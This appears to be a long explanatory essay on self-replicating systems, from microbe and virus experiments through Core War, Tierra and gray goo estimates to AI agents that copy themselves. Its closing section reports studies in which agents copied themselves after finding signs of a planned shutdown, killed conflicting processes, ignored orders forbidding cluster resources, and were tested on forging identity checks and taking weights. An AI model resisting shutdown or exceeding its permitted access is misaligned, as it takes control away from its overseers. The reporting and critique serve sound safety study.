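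The researchers grew bacteria and viruses in 192 small wells on two plastic plates. Every 12 hours a robot moved a sample from each well into fresh liquid and carried small amounts between wells. Typically, bacteria filled a well, viruses arrived and killed them, the viruses were diluted away because they had no hosts left, and new bacteria could then settle in the empty well. Viruses survived in the long run only by reaching other wells that still had bacteria. In one treatment, material moved only between neighbouring wells, while in others it could move between any two.

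Rapacious viruses won when they shared a well with viruses that the researchers called prudent, but prudent viruses were more productive when they had a well to themselves. Local movement favoured the prudent viruses, while movement between any two wells favoured the rapacious ones.

Some invented numbers show how both results can be true. Suppose a well holds 1,000 bacteria. A rapacious virus produces 50 offspring from each bacterium it infects, and a prudent one produces 80 because it gives them more time to develop. Alone in the well, the rapacious type produces 50,000 offspring and the prudent type 80,000. When they share the well, the rapacious type infects 900 of the bacteria first, so it produces 45,000 offspring and the prudent type only 8,000. The prudent type therefore does well only if it seldom shares a well with the rapacious type.

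When viruses can move only locally, a rapacious strain is soon surrounded by wells it has emptied, while prudent strains elsewhere still have bacteria. If viruses can move anywhere, rapacious ones keep arriving in wells full of bacteria, including those where prudent viruses live. Every treatment used the same bacteria and original viruses, so the experiment is good evidence that the pattern of movement alone can determine whether restraint evolves. But it used one virus and one host in a simple environment, so it doesn't show how strong the effect would be elsewhere.

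### Bacteria that poisoned their own medium

A population can also destroy the substrate its members share, without any of them attacking a host. In *Ecological Suicide in Microbes* (2018), Christoph Ratzke, Jonas Denk and Jeff Gore grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a liquid containing sugar. The bacteria made the liquid more acidic as they fed, and at high densities the acidity killed the whole population within about a day. The researchers found the same outcome in a wide variety of other microbes, some of which made their surroundings too alkaline instead.

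Several tests supported the idea that acidity was the cause. When the researchers added more buffer, a substance that resists changes in acidity, the bacteria survived. Treatments that helped the bacteria grow could drive them extinct, because a larger population produced more acid. Harmful substances such as antibiotics could save them by keeping their numbers down. In some conditions the population swung between high and low numbers from one transfer to the next. A dense culture nearly wiped itself out, and the few survivors started a sparse one that grew back.

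Worsening congestion had slowed Slammer's copies, but the bacteria kept multiplying as the acid built up. By the time the acid was strong enough to stop their growth, it was also about to kill them.

Producing less acid would not have helped an individual bacterium in the mixed liquid, because it would have lived in the same acidity as all the others. If producing less also meant feeding more slowly, it would have left fewer descendants. A population of cells that all produced less acid could have survived, but only if something kept faster-feeding cells out. However, the bacteria died in closed containers. In soil, bacteria in neighbouring patches could survive and resettle the empty ones, as in Kerr's wells.

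### Restraint in computer programs

The internet resembles the treatment in which viruses could move between any two wells. A copy of Witty could attack a machine on another continent as easily as one in the same building, so running out of nearby machines did little to limit its spread. Floppy disks moved mostly among people who knew one another, so a virus that ruined the disks could run out of nearby hosts or, as at Lehigh, reach people who had discussed the problem with one another.

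Even on a network with only local connections, the programs described so far could not have evolved restraint, which requires copies that differ in how much harm they do and pass those differences on. Witty's working code was the same in every copy, and its outbreak peaked in less than an hour. People made milder and harsher variants of viruses such as Stoned by editing the code. The delay before Witty did its damage, which determined how far it could spread, was a number its author had written into the program.

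## Experiments with programs that share one memory

Researchers have built simulated worlds in which programs can evolve and all share the memory they copy themselves into. A new copy may have to overwrite an older one, so these worlds are a direct test of whether replicators ruin the memory they depend on.

### Barricelli's numbers

The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first such experiments between 1953 and 1956, on a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to *Digital Genesis* (2015), he wanted to start a process of unlimited evolution. His world was a row of 512 cells, each of which was empty or held a whole number. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, repeated some of his experiments and set out the rules:

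1. In each generation, a number moves by its own value. A 3 moves three cells to the right, and a −3 moves three to the left.
2. If it lands where another number was in the previous generation, it also makes a second copy. The other number's value sets how far this copy lies from the starting cell.
3. If two numbers land on the same cell, they collide. Barricelli tried several rules for collisions, such as adding the two numbers together or deleting both.

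Suppose a 3 starts in cell 10 and a 1 starts in cell 13, with nothing else nearby.

| Generation | Cells holding a 3 | Cells holding a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 1 | 11, 13 | 14 |
| 2 | 12, 14, 16 | 15 |
| 3 | 13, 15, 17, 19 | 16, 18 |

In each of these three steps, one of the 3s lands where the 1 has just been, so the next generation has one more 3. In the last step, the 1 also lands where a 3 has just been, so it makes a second copy too. Without the 1, a single 3 would move along the row and never multiply. Barricelli's parasites were similarly dependent, on a larger scale. They were groups of numbers that could reproduce only when another group was present, and that other group sometimes survived and sometimes died.

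A world could also stop changing. If every cell holds a 1, each 1 moves one cell to the right, so every cell receives another 1 and the next generation is identical. New numbers arise only from collisions, so any pattern that fills the world without causing collisions is permanent. Barricelli described early runs that ended this way. Ashford and colleagues report that self-reproducing groups appeared in worlds with the same rule everywhere but did not keep evolving, while worlds with different rules in different places stayed active for longer.

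These runs lost their variety, but the means of copying survived. The numbers could not damage it because the program that applied the rules was outside the 512 cells.

### Core War and the Imp

In Core War, the copying instructions are in the shared memory too, so other programs can destroy them. Dewdney introduced the game in his magazine column in 1984, after hearing a garbled story about Creeper and Reaper. Two programs start at random places in one memory, typically 8,000 addresses joined in a circle. They take turns executing one instruction each, and either can write anywhere in the memory. A program loses when it has nothing left it can execute.

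The simplest program, and according to corewar.info's *Imps* probably the first, is a single instruction, MOV 0 1. It copies whatever is at its own address to the next address. The computer then moves on to the next address, where it finds the instruction it has just copied. Here are the first four steps:

| | Address 0 | Address 1 | Address 2 | Address 3 | Address 4 | Next to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
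| Start | MOV 0 1 | old contents | old contents | old contents | old contents | Address 0 |
| Step 1 | MOV 0 1 | MOV 0 1 | old contents | old contents | old contents | Address 1 |
| Step 2 | MOV 0 1 | MOV 0 1 | MOV 0 1 | old contents | old contents | Address 2 |
| Step 3 | MOV 0 1 | MOV 0 1 | MOV 0 1 | MOV 0 1 | old contents | Address 3 |
| Step 4 | MOV 0 1 | MOV 0 1 | MOV 0 1 | MOV 0 1 | MOV 0 1 | Address 4 |

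An Imp alone in a memory of 8,000 addresses would overwrite everything else in 7,999 steps. It would then keep circling the memory and copying itself over its earlier copies, because every address it reached would already hold the one instruction it needs.

According to Dewdney's *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory*, a program that an Imp runs into usually keeps running until it jumps back to code that the Imp has overwritten. It then executes the Imp's instruction, MOV 0 1, and becomes a second Imp. A two-instruction defence prevents this by repeatedly writing a zero to the address just in front of the program, where an Imp would arrive.

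Programs in Core War can also use up processor time. The SPL instruction splits a program into two streams of execution, which must share the one instruction that each side gets per turn. Dewdney notes that each of 1,000 Imps moves 1,000 times more slowly than a single Imp. Together they overwrite no more addresses per turn than one Imp would, much as ten copies of Slammer behind one narrow link could send no more packets than one copy.

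MICE, by Chip Wendell, won the first international tournament against 30 other programs. It had eight instructions and kept placing new copies of itself 833 addresses further on. Each copy stopped running if its own first entry was no longer zero, so an Imp could not easily take it over. Many copies died in a typical battle, but MICE made new ones fast enough to survive.

### Coreworld

Steen Rasmussen and colleagues adapted Core War to study evolution and ran MICE under harsher conditions. *Core-Evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989) calls their system VENUS, and their 1990 journal paper calls it Coreworld. It had 3,584 addresses, each holding one of ten kinds of instruction, and at most 220 instructions could run at each update. A program could overwrite anything within a set distance of itself. MOV, the copying instruction, sometimes produced a random instruction instead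 of a true copy.

Human-designed programs, including the tournament entries, did not last. In runs that began with MICE, its copies soon picked up errors and could no longer reproduce, but parts of them still worked. A damaged copy could turn into a short loop that repeatedly wrote the same instruction into the surrounding memory. These loops overwrote the programs around them and filled long stretches of memory with identical instructions.

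What came next depended on which instructions the loops had multiplied. These are some of the states that Rasmussen and colleagues found after roughly 100,000 updates or more:

| Most common instructions | Copies | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| SPL and MOV | Over 800 of each | Two large, stable structures that moved and kept copying |
| CMP (compare) | Over 2,800 | Small programs moving and jumping everywhere |
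| SPL, with only 42 MOVs | 1,276 | Bursts that died out in one place and began again in another |
| ADD | 1,323 | Only 78 of 220 possible streams still running |
| JMZ (jump if zero) | 2,654 | Only 60 streams still running |

The mixture of SPL and MOV lasted because MOV copied both instructions and SPL supplied new streams of execution to run the copies. When the researchers allowed programs to write anywhere in memory, a similar mixture took over almost all of it.

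The worlds full of ADD or JMZ had collapsed. Most of the remaining streams of execution were stuck on instructions that jumped to themselves. Rasmussen and colleagues link such collapses to the near-extinction of MOV. A loop that filled the memory with ADD overwrote the MOV instructions on which all copying depended, and at first this did the loop no harm, as in a tragedy of the commons. The memory still worked, and new streams still started at random, but almost no instructions were left that could change its contents.

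This is the clearest example in these experiments of copies destroying what copying needs, but it does not test overwriting alone, because copying errors created the faulty loops. The supply of computing resources also mattered. When it was low, a condition the researchers called the desert, they found mostly simple loops and nothing that took over.

### Tierra's two protections

The ecologist Thomas Ray designed Tierra to keep programs from destroying one another on contact, a problem he criticized in simulations like Core War (Ray, 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). As an equivalent of the cell membrane, he gave each program sole permission to write in its own block of memory, though other programs could still read and run the code there. To reproduce, a program requested a second block, copied itself into it one instruction at a time, and then released the copy to run independently.

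Because write protection stops programs from taking space by overwriting one another, something else has to free memory. Ray's memory held 60,000 instructions and his first program was 80 long, so there was room for 750 programs of that length. Starting from one program, unhindered doubling would exceed that number at the tenth doubling. Ray therefore added the "reaper", which kept the programs in a queue and removed those at the front when memory became too full. Programs moved forward as they aged, and moved faster if their instructions caused errors.

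Ray had written only that first program, but copying errors and random changes to memory soon produced others, including parasites. One common parasite had 45 instructions and no copying code, so it searched for a neighbour's copying code and ran that instead. This did not damage the neighbour, but the parasite had less to copy, so it reproduced faster and took up space the neighbour's offspring could have used. The parasites could not replace their hosts entirely, because a parasite could not reproduce without a host nearby. Later programs resisted the parasites, and some took over the parasites' processor time to copy themselves.

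With write protection in place, Tierra's programs competed by using one another's code instead of erasing it. In Coreworld, the most similar system without that protection, programs did erase one another's code, sometimes until copying almost stopped. The comparison is loose because Ray had also given Tierra an instruction set that coped better with random changes.

If Tierra had kept write protection but lost the reaper, reproduction would have stopped when the memory was full. Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, that the programs would live forever and "there wouldn't be any room for anyone else to be born". He was explaining the design, not reporting a run, but his conclusion follows from the rules. Existing programs would stay intact but no new ones could start, as on a computer that has reached its limit on processes.

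### Replicators that nobody wrote

A world with neither protection need not collapse as some of the Coreworld runs did. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled a memory with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each. They treated every string as a program in a tiny language in which only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, or epoch, the computer did the following:

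1. It picked two programs at random and joined them end to end.
2. It ran the result, which could read and write anywhere in its 128 bytes, up to a limit of about 8,000 steps.
3. It cut the result in half and put both halves back.

The computer repeated this for other random pairs. The researchers didn't supply a program that could copy itself or reward copying, but self-replicators took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. The researchers detected each takeover by compressing the whole memory, since a memory full of near-identical programs compresses much better than a random one.

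A new replicator was easy to destroy. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one handwritten replicator into a random memory, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs. Half the time it was the second program in its pair, where the first could overwrite it before it ran. Once established, a replicator typically took over at least half the memory in a number of epochs proportional to the logarithm of the number of programs. When programs could interact only with close neighbours on a grid, the takeover was much slower and different replicators could coexist.

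The takeovers erased nearly everything already in memory, but copying continued and the replicators kept changing. In one run traced in detail, zeros spread through the memory after the first replicator appeared. That replicator could not tolerate them, and a new family of replicators took over. The design helped prevent a permanent collapse because the computer ran programs from the beginning in every epoch, whatever state they were in. In Coreworld, by contrast, execution could get stuck.

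Replicators also arose when the programs used the instructions of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s, in an emulator. Ray had doubted that real machine languages could support much evolution, because almost any change breaks a program. The Z80 result suggests that he was too pessimistic about very short programs (these were 16 bytes long). Longer replicators are much less likely to appear by chance, because each additional byte that must have one exact value makes a match 256 times rarer. In a language called SUBLEQ, the shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes, and none appeared by chance in billions of executions.

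Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another. Members of the same Google team have since challenged that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that detects a replicator as soon as it appears, before any takeover. In the interacting system, they checked an average of 5 million programs before finding the first replicator, compared with 29 million when they drew programs entirely at random. But random drawing took only 94,000 programs when they made about half the bytes instructions and slightly favoured one other useful value.

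The comparison depends on proportions that the researchers chose with some idea of what a replicator needs. When they changed only one byte in 200 at a time, with every value equally likely, they had to search 950 million programs to find a replicator. Still, their results show that a replicator can appear without programs interacting, although it must interact with other programs to take over, because it spreads by overwriting them.

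### Language models writing Core War programs

A language model can make more useful changes to a program than random errors do. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a project by MIT and the company Sakana AI, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to write and revise Core War programs. In each round, the system repeatedly revised programs and kept the best versions until one did well against the winners of all earlier rounds.

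The scoring rewarded programs for surviving and for destroying others. At each step of a battle, the programs still running shared a fixed number of points. In a battle between two programs, each scores 1 if both survive to the end. If one destroys the other halfway through, the survivor scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5.

A program that the model wrote in a single attempt beat only 1.7% of 294 programs written by people. The system then evolved a separate opponent for each of the 294. For 96.3% of the human programs, at least one evolved program could win or draw, but the average evolved program could do so against only 27.9%. Programs from the runs with many rounds were less specialised, and one of the best beat about 80% of a set of human programs.

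The most successful programs started many streams of execution but used relatively little of the memory. An opponent had to stop every stream to win. Among programs with few streams, those that spread across more memory did better. The low memory use of the most successful programs is not evidence that restraint evolved, because the scoring did not reward leaving memory intact. Every battle also began with a fresh memory, so damage done in one battle had no effect on the next.

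### How real computers differ

Modern operating systems protect memory much as Tierra did. They give each running program its own memory, and the processor blocks attempts to write outside it. A fork bomb on such a machine can use up memory, but it cannot overwrite other programs as an Imp would. Computers running DOS in the 1980s did not have this protection. Linux also has a kind of reaper that kills a program when memory runs out. It chooses mainly by how much memory each program uses, so it may kill a large, useful program and leave many small copies running.

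Files have less protection, because a program can usually overwrite any file that its user can. This makes a person's home directory more like Coreworld than like Tierra. The second Shai-Hulud worm needed no special access to delete the files there.

The programs in these experiments had no backups and could not repair the memory they shared, but the experimenters had backups outside it. Rasmussen and colleagues could save a whole memory and continue the run later, and according to Messenger, Tierra saved interesting programs to disk for later experiments. A collapse was permanent only within a run, because the experimenters could always start another. The operators of real computers have the same advantage as long as the self-copying programs cannot reach the backups.

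Ray ran Tierra on a simulated machine partly because he feared that evolving programs could become viruses or worms that were hard to eradicate. His programs were only data on the real computer, so they could not damage the simulator that ran them. Programs that run directly on a computer can sometimes damage the software beneath them, as the CIH virus did when it erased the BIOS.

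## Self-replicating machines and the gray goo argument

A self-copying program changes only what is stored in existing computers, but a machine that built copies of itself from ordinary matter would use that matter up. If it could feed on living things, it might continue until it had consumed them. People call this possibility gray goo, a name that Second Life users later borrowed for their self-copying objects.

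### Drexler's replicator

In *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined a replicator smaller than a living cell, with robot arms that put atoms in place according to instructions on a tape. He assumed that the machine would contain a billion atoms and could place a million a second, so it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium.

In a bottle of suitable chemicals, the replicator and its descendants would double 36 times in ten hours. Drexler put the result at over 68 billion copies. The exact figure is 2^36 = 68,719,476,736, or about 69 billion. His more startling claims, that the copies would weigh a ton within a day and more than the Earth within two, are also correct as arithmetic. If the atoms are mostly carbon, each replicator weighs about 2 × 10^−17 kg:

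| Doublings | Time | Total mass |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 10 hours | 1.4 milligrams |
| 66 | 18 hours | More than a ton |
| 138 | 38 hours | More than the Earth |
| 157 | 44 hours | More than the Sun |

Drexler knew the later rows were impossible and added that the chemicals would run out long before then. A bottle holding a kilogram of chemicals would be empty in under 16 hours.

The copying time is a guess about a machine nobody has built. J. Storrs Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems* describes a simple design that would need about 28 hours per copy. At that rate, 36 doublings would take six weeks.

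Drexler's warning about gray goo comes in a later chapter and concerns a more capable machine than the replicator in the bottle, which runs on chemicals that somebody has prepared for it. He imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. He concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers".

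### How fast replicators could consume living matter

Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, wrote that nobody had yet assessed this danger systematically. He made a first attempt in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). "Ecophagy" means eating the environment.

He estimated that the smallest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10^15 kg, and 23% of that is carbon. Replicators built mainly of carbon could therefore reach about 1.2 × 10^15 kg, leaving the rest as sludge. If nothing slowed them down, the descendants of one replicator would reach that mass in 7,600 seconds, or about two hours. This assumes that every new part starts working before its copy is complete. If each copy had to be finished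 first, the process would take 109 doublings, or three hours.

Shortages of raw material would slow replication. The designs that Freitas examined contained up to 8% sulfur by weight, but the human body, which he used to represent living matter, contains 0.2%. A replicator that had to collect sulfur from living things could take up to 41 times as long to copy itself. Designers might find substitutes for some scarce elements.

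Energy is less of an obstacle, because living things would be fuel as well as raw material. The living matter on a square metre of land holds roughly ten times the energy that sunlight delivers there in eight hours. Ordinary rock contains little usable energy and very little carbon, so Freitas worried about the planet's living surface rather than the ground beneath it. The fuel might still run out before the replicators had used all the carbon, because diamond-like materials store more energy than the living matter they would be made from. Much of the leftover carbon might end up in the air as carbon dioxide.

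The replicators would also have to travel. If they drifted on the wind at 10 metres per second, they would need over three weeks to reach the other side of the Earth from a single release site. Releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites would cut that to six hours, and a million sites would cut it to 40 minutes. Distance would therefore slow an accident, which starts in one place, much more than a planned attack.

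### Waste heat

The tightest limit in Freitas's analysis is waste heat. He assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules. The population could double freely until this heat had warmed the Earth's surface to the highest temperature the replicators could work in, or the highest their makers thought would escape notice. After that, the replicators could not release heat any faster. Each doubling releases twice as much heat as the one before, so it would take twice as long. If the last doubling takes time t, the whole heat-limited phase takes t + t/2 + t/4 and so on, or about 2t.

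For a limit of 27 °C, this phase would begin when the replicators weighed 0.001% as much as all living matter, with about 17 doublings still to go. From then on, a design that could copy itself faster would have no advantage.

Freitas's main result is that replicators which warmed the Earth by only about 4 °C would need about 20 months to finish. He thought climate measurements would immediately reveal warming of about that size. But his formula gives 20 months for the last doubling alone, so by his own reasoning the whole phase would take more than three years.

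A second problem makes his times too long. The 100 megajoules apply to each kilogram of finished replicators, but to get his results, Freitas must have multiplied that figure by the mass of all living matter, which is more than four times the mass of the finished replicators. That gives 5 × 10^23 joules. Replicators that fed on living matter could not give off that much heat, because Freitas estimated that burning all of it would release only about 10^23 joules. The last column of the table counts only the finished replicators.

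| Average surface temperature | Last doubling, by Freitas's formula | Whole heat-limited phase, by the same formula | Whole phase, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (4 °C of warming in his model) | 20 months | 39 months | 4.5 months |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 7 months | 26 days |
| 100 °C | 16 days | 1 month | 4 days |

His broader conclusion still holds after the correction, since 4.5 months is over a thousand times longer than two hours. That conclusion depends much more on the assumption of 100 megajoules. Drexler had suggested that extremely efficient machines might waste only a thousandth as much energy. Freitas calculated that the last doubling could then take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the environment, though he knew of no design that could achieve this.

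### Speed against concealment

Replicators that worked fast would heat their surroundings enough for satellites to detect. Slower ones could avoid detection by heat, but they would need many years, and people could find them by sampling soil, water and air. Plants would also be growing back, and Freitas estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of living matter a year to outpace regrowth.

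Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined allowed early detection. The claim looks weakest for "gray dust", airborne replicators that would use sunlight to build themselves from carbon dioxide and other gases. Their numbers would keep doubling until they shaded one another, and then grow at a steady rate. By the time the doubling stopped, they would have blocked the sunlight that plants need. Freitas calculated that they could reach that point about three and a half hours after dimming the sun by 1%, which existing instruments could detect. The calculation ignores travel time, so it applies to replicators that somebody has already spread around the world. He expected better dust monitors to give an earlier warning.

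A warning helps only if someone is watching for it and has a defence ready. Freitas recommended constant infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface, a long research programme on countermeasures, and an immediate international ban on experiments with artificial life in physical hardware. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Ralph Merkle judged that effective countermeasures were feasible but would take significant effort to develop. They opposed a ban on all nanotechnology research because they expected it to fail and to hold back the responsible groups who would otherwise work on defences.

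### Drexler's revised view

By 2004 Drexler no longer regarded an accident as the main danger. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which he wrote with Chris Phoenix, argued that people could build things atom by atom without any free-living replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), he described the alternative as a desktop factory with a fan and small rubber feet. Such a factory could make parts for another factory, so production could still grow exponentially. But it would need people to supply prepared chemicals, power and instructions, and it could not move about or feed on plants.

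A replicator that lived in the wild would have to find its own food, digest many kinds of material and carry its own instructions. None of these abilities would make it a better factory. Drexler therefore saw no incentive for anyone to do the difficult work of building one, and he called gray goo "an obsolete distraction". Freitas had already concluded that a replicator able to consume the biosphere would take a long, deliberate effort to develop and was very unlikely to arise by accident alone.

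Some software accidents, such as those with the Xerox worm and ANIMAL, happened because copying was already part of a useful or playful program. If ordinary factories contain no free-living replicator, a fault in one cannot release anything comparable. This is a strong reply to the fear of a laboratory accident, but it is weaker if engineers choose to build free-living replicators for some other purpose, such as cleaning up pollution, and make a mistake.

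It also does not rule out deliberate construction. Drexler agreed that no physical law forbids runaway replication, and thought the chief danger was how people would choose to use powerful technologies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued more forcefully in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* that safeguards against accidental replicators do not remove the threat of gray goo, and that people would need a defensive system before such replicators became possible.

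A lack of commercial incentive would not deter everyone, since Chen Ing-hau wrote the CIH virus without a commercial motive. But he was a student with an ordinary computer, while the maker of a gray goo replicator would need manufacturing technology that does not exist yet and then a long development effort. The disagreement is largely about how long that difficulty would last. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy feared that small groups would eventually need only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials.

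Freitas also considered replicators that multiply quietly, then stop copying and only destroy, so an attacker would not have to convert all living matter into replicators. As with the CIH virus, the damage would begin after the spread and so would not slow it. Defenders would have the advantage while the replicators were still multiplying, because disabling a machine usually takes less effort than building one. Freitas thought that once the destruction began, only defences prepared in advance would remain fully effective.

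Critics doubted that this settled much. In May 2000, Hal Finney posted *Freitas on Gray Goo* to a mailing list, thanking Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a vague debate but listing several concerns. Someone replied to Finney that even if Freitas was right in every detail, he had not shown a safe path to nanotechnology, because an arms race could produce advanced aircraft and large numbers of nuclear weapons long before anyone fought with microscopic replicators.

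### The same limits applied to software

Joy, who had worked on computer networks for 25 years, thought physical replicators were much more dangerous than digital ones. He wrote that uncontrolled copying on a network at worst disables a machine or takes down the network, whereas self-copying machines could do substantial damage in the physical world. The distinction is less sharp than that, because Slammer interfered with an emergency call centre, and some owners whose computers CIH had attacked had to replace a circuit board. Still, the limits that Freitas studied apply very differently to programs.

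A program needs hardly any material to copy itself. Storing 69 billion copies of Slammer, at 404 bytes each, would take about 28 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks. A program can also spread without wind, since a packet can reach the other side of the world in well under a second. Growing from one copy to 69 billion takes 36 doublings, which would take about five minutes at Slammer's early doubling time of 8.5 seconds, compared with ten hours for Drexler's replicator.

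Slammer could double at most about 16 times, far short of 36, because only about 75,000 machines were vulnerable to it. Drexler's replicator builds a new machine each time it copies itself, so its numbers can grow for as long as it has raw material and energy. A program can only copy itself onto a computer that people have already built and that is switched on and able to run it. Growth levels off in both cases, as on the logistic curve, but a worm reaches its limit when it runs out of computers, even if plenty of silicon and electricity remain.

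The two also differ in how much they depend on people. Replicators that ate plants would find fuel wherever they found raw material, without anyone's help, whereas programs need people to supply electricity and repair hardware. Programs that stopped people or power stations from doing this work would stop running too. Drexler described the same kind of dependence in larger self-copying machines, writing that if they needed computer chips made elsewhere, this would help keep them "on a firm leash".

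Fast copying makes both physical replicators and worms easier to detect, the former by their heat and the latter by their traffic. A worm that copied itself slowly enough to hide would not need the months or years that a cool-running replicator would. It would only have to send few enough packets to pass unnoticed among ordinary traffic, and it might need to infect only some thousands of machines.

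According to The Kurzweil Library's *Gingrich and Kurzweil*, Kurzweil said that defenders had stayed one or two steps ahead of computer viruses, and he hoped they would do at least as well against engineered biological ones. The history of worms only partly supports his optimism, since Slammer spread even though a patch already existed. Freitas preferred defensive robots that could not replicate, which would make them less likely than Welchia to cause trouble. Joy thought a worldwide defence of this kind would itself be too dangerous to use.

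People have usually recovered from worms by cleaning machines and restoring files, as Maersk did after NotPetya. This works because a restored file is as good as the original and the computer can still run it. People could use seed banks and surviving populations to replant some of what gray goo destroyed, but they could not bring back a species with no surviving members or stored seeds.

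## AI agents that copy themselves or delete the systems they work on

The Slammer worm fit into 404 bytes. Copying an AI agent can take about that much data or 300 million times as much, depending on which part of the agent is copied to the new machine.

### Three things that can be copied

The largest part of an agent is its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an Alibaba model that anyone can download, at about 119 gigabytes. Sending that much over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take more than two and a half hours. The new host must also have suitable graphics processors (GPUs), and this model ran on two expensive ones. But once the copy is running, it needs nothing from the company that made the model, so no single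 company can switch off all the copies.

An agent that runs on someone else's model has much less data to copy. OpenClaw, an agent program that became popular in early 2026, stores what distinguishes one agent from another in a few text files containing its instructions, personality and notes on earlier work. The files total some tens of kilobytes and take a fraction of a second to send, and the rest of the program is free to download. To copy itself, such an agent would have to get an account on another computer, install the program, copy the files and start it.

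Keeping the copy running is harder, because each step it takes requires a request to a model, which somebody usually has to pay for. The agent might use its owner's card, earn money or cheat people out of it. The model's provider could refuse the requests, the hosting company could close the account, and a bank could stop the payments. These measures might not stop the agent permanently, since it could switch to another provider or to a model that anyone can run. The most likely harms are scams, spam and wasted computing, much like those of ordinary computer viruses.

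Self-copying can involve as little as a passage of text that makes an agent repeat it to other agents, without copying the model or the agent's files. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi, in which such a passage spread between AI applications through the stored documents they consult. The passage can spread only if agents read messages from strangers and act on them, so the people who run those agents can stop it by filtering what the agents read or limiting what they may send.

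### The Fudan tests

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on parts of self-replication and judged the risk low. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process with 32 models that could run locally, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They gave each model a command line and the access key to a second virtual machine, and told it to replicate itself there. A trial succeeded if both the model and the agent program were running on the second machine and answered a greeting.

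Each of the 32 models had ten trials, and 11 models copied themselves at least once. The best two each succeeded in seven trials, and a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to copy themselves more often.

Critics often object that copying files is not a new capability, and they are right. Computer viruses have done it since the 1980s, and the folder the agents had to copy already contained scripts for starting the model and the agent. But the agents still had to work out the steps themselves, because the researchers gave no instructions for them and had left necessary packages off the installation list. An agent can also inspect the new machine first and change its plan when a command fails, whereas the Stoned virus always wrote to the same disk address, whatever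 was there.

That flexibility can also cause damage. Some of the Fudan agents shut down other programs that conflicted with the copy they were trying to start. In one trial of an earlier experiment by the same group, an agent mistakenly ended its own process.

Pan and colleagues also report that some agents copied themselves without an explicit instruction after finding signs of a planned shutdown. They describe these as successful cases, which shows that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

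### Testing the parts separately

Outside a laboratory, an agent would have to obtain a second machine itself. *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore covers four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping the copies running. It has 20 families of tasks, such as signing up for a cloud account or passing an identity check with forged documents. It simulates services such as payment processors where possible.

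The best of seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. The score was the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so an agent can reach 50% if a single attempt works 6.7% of the time. Such an agent would pass four of these tasks in a row, each on the first attempt, about once in 50,000 tries. Real agents can often retry, so their odds would be better, but good scores on separate tasks are weak evidence that an agent could replicate from start to finish. The AI Security Institute similarly said that failing the separate tasks is evidence of safety, but that passing all of them would not guarantee that a model could replicate.

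All the models failed the identity check. They also had trouble setting up lasting copies from scratch and getting weights past realistic defences.

Models' success rate on the AI Security Institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute saw these gains only in controlled, simplified environments and had not yet found evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

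### Extra copies that nobody requested

An agent that manages a busy service may have a good reason to start more copies of itself. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 21 agents jobs of this kind on a cluster, a group of computers managed as one. In one job, the agent had to keep a question-answering service responding within 50 milliseconds as demand rose. The instructions did not mention replication, but the agent could use a standard command to change the number of copies.

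Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both solved the problem in all ten trials. Claude Sonnet 4 started 20 new copies in total, or two per trial, and never more than the job needed. Qwen2.5-72B started 66, and more than the job needed in every trial. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half the agents had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication.

"Uncontrolled" is a strong word for this. The command is meant to start copies, the cluster's owner had given the agent permission to use it, and the worst model averaged fewer than seven copies. Nothing escaped or kept multiplying. The test is better evidence of waste than of uncontrolled replication. On a shared cluster, an agent that starts three times as many copies as it needs takes computing power from other services, even if it never leaves its assigned machines.

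The researchers also tried forbidding the agents to use any cluster resources, which conflicted with the job.

| Model | Trials with new copies, normal instructions | Trials with new copies, resources forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| o4-mini | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B, without step-by-step reasoning | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

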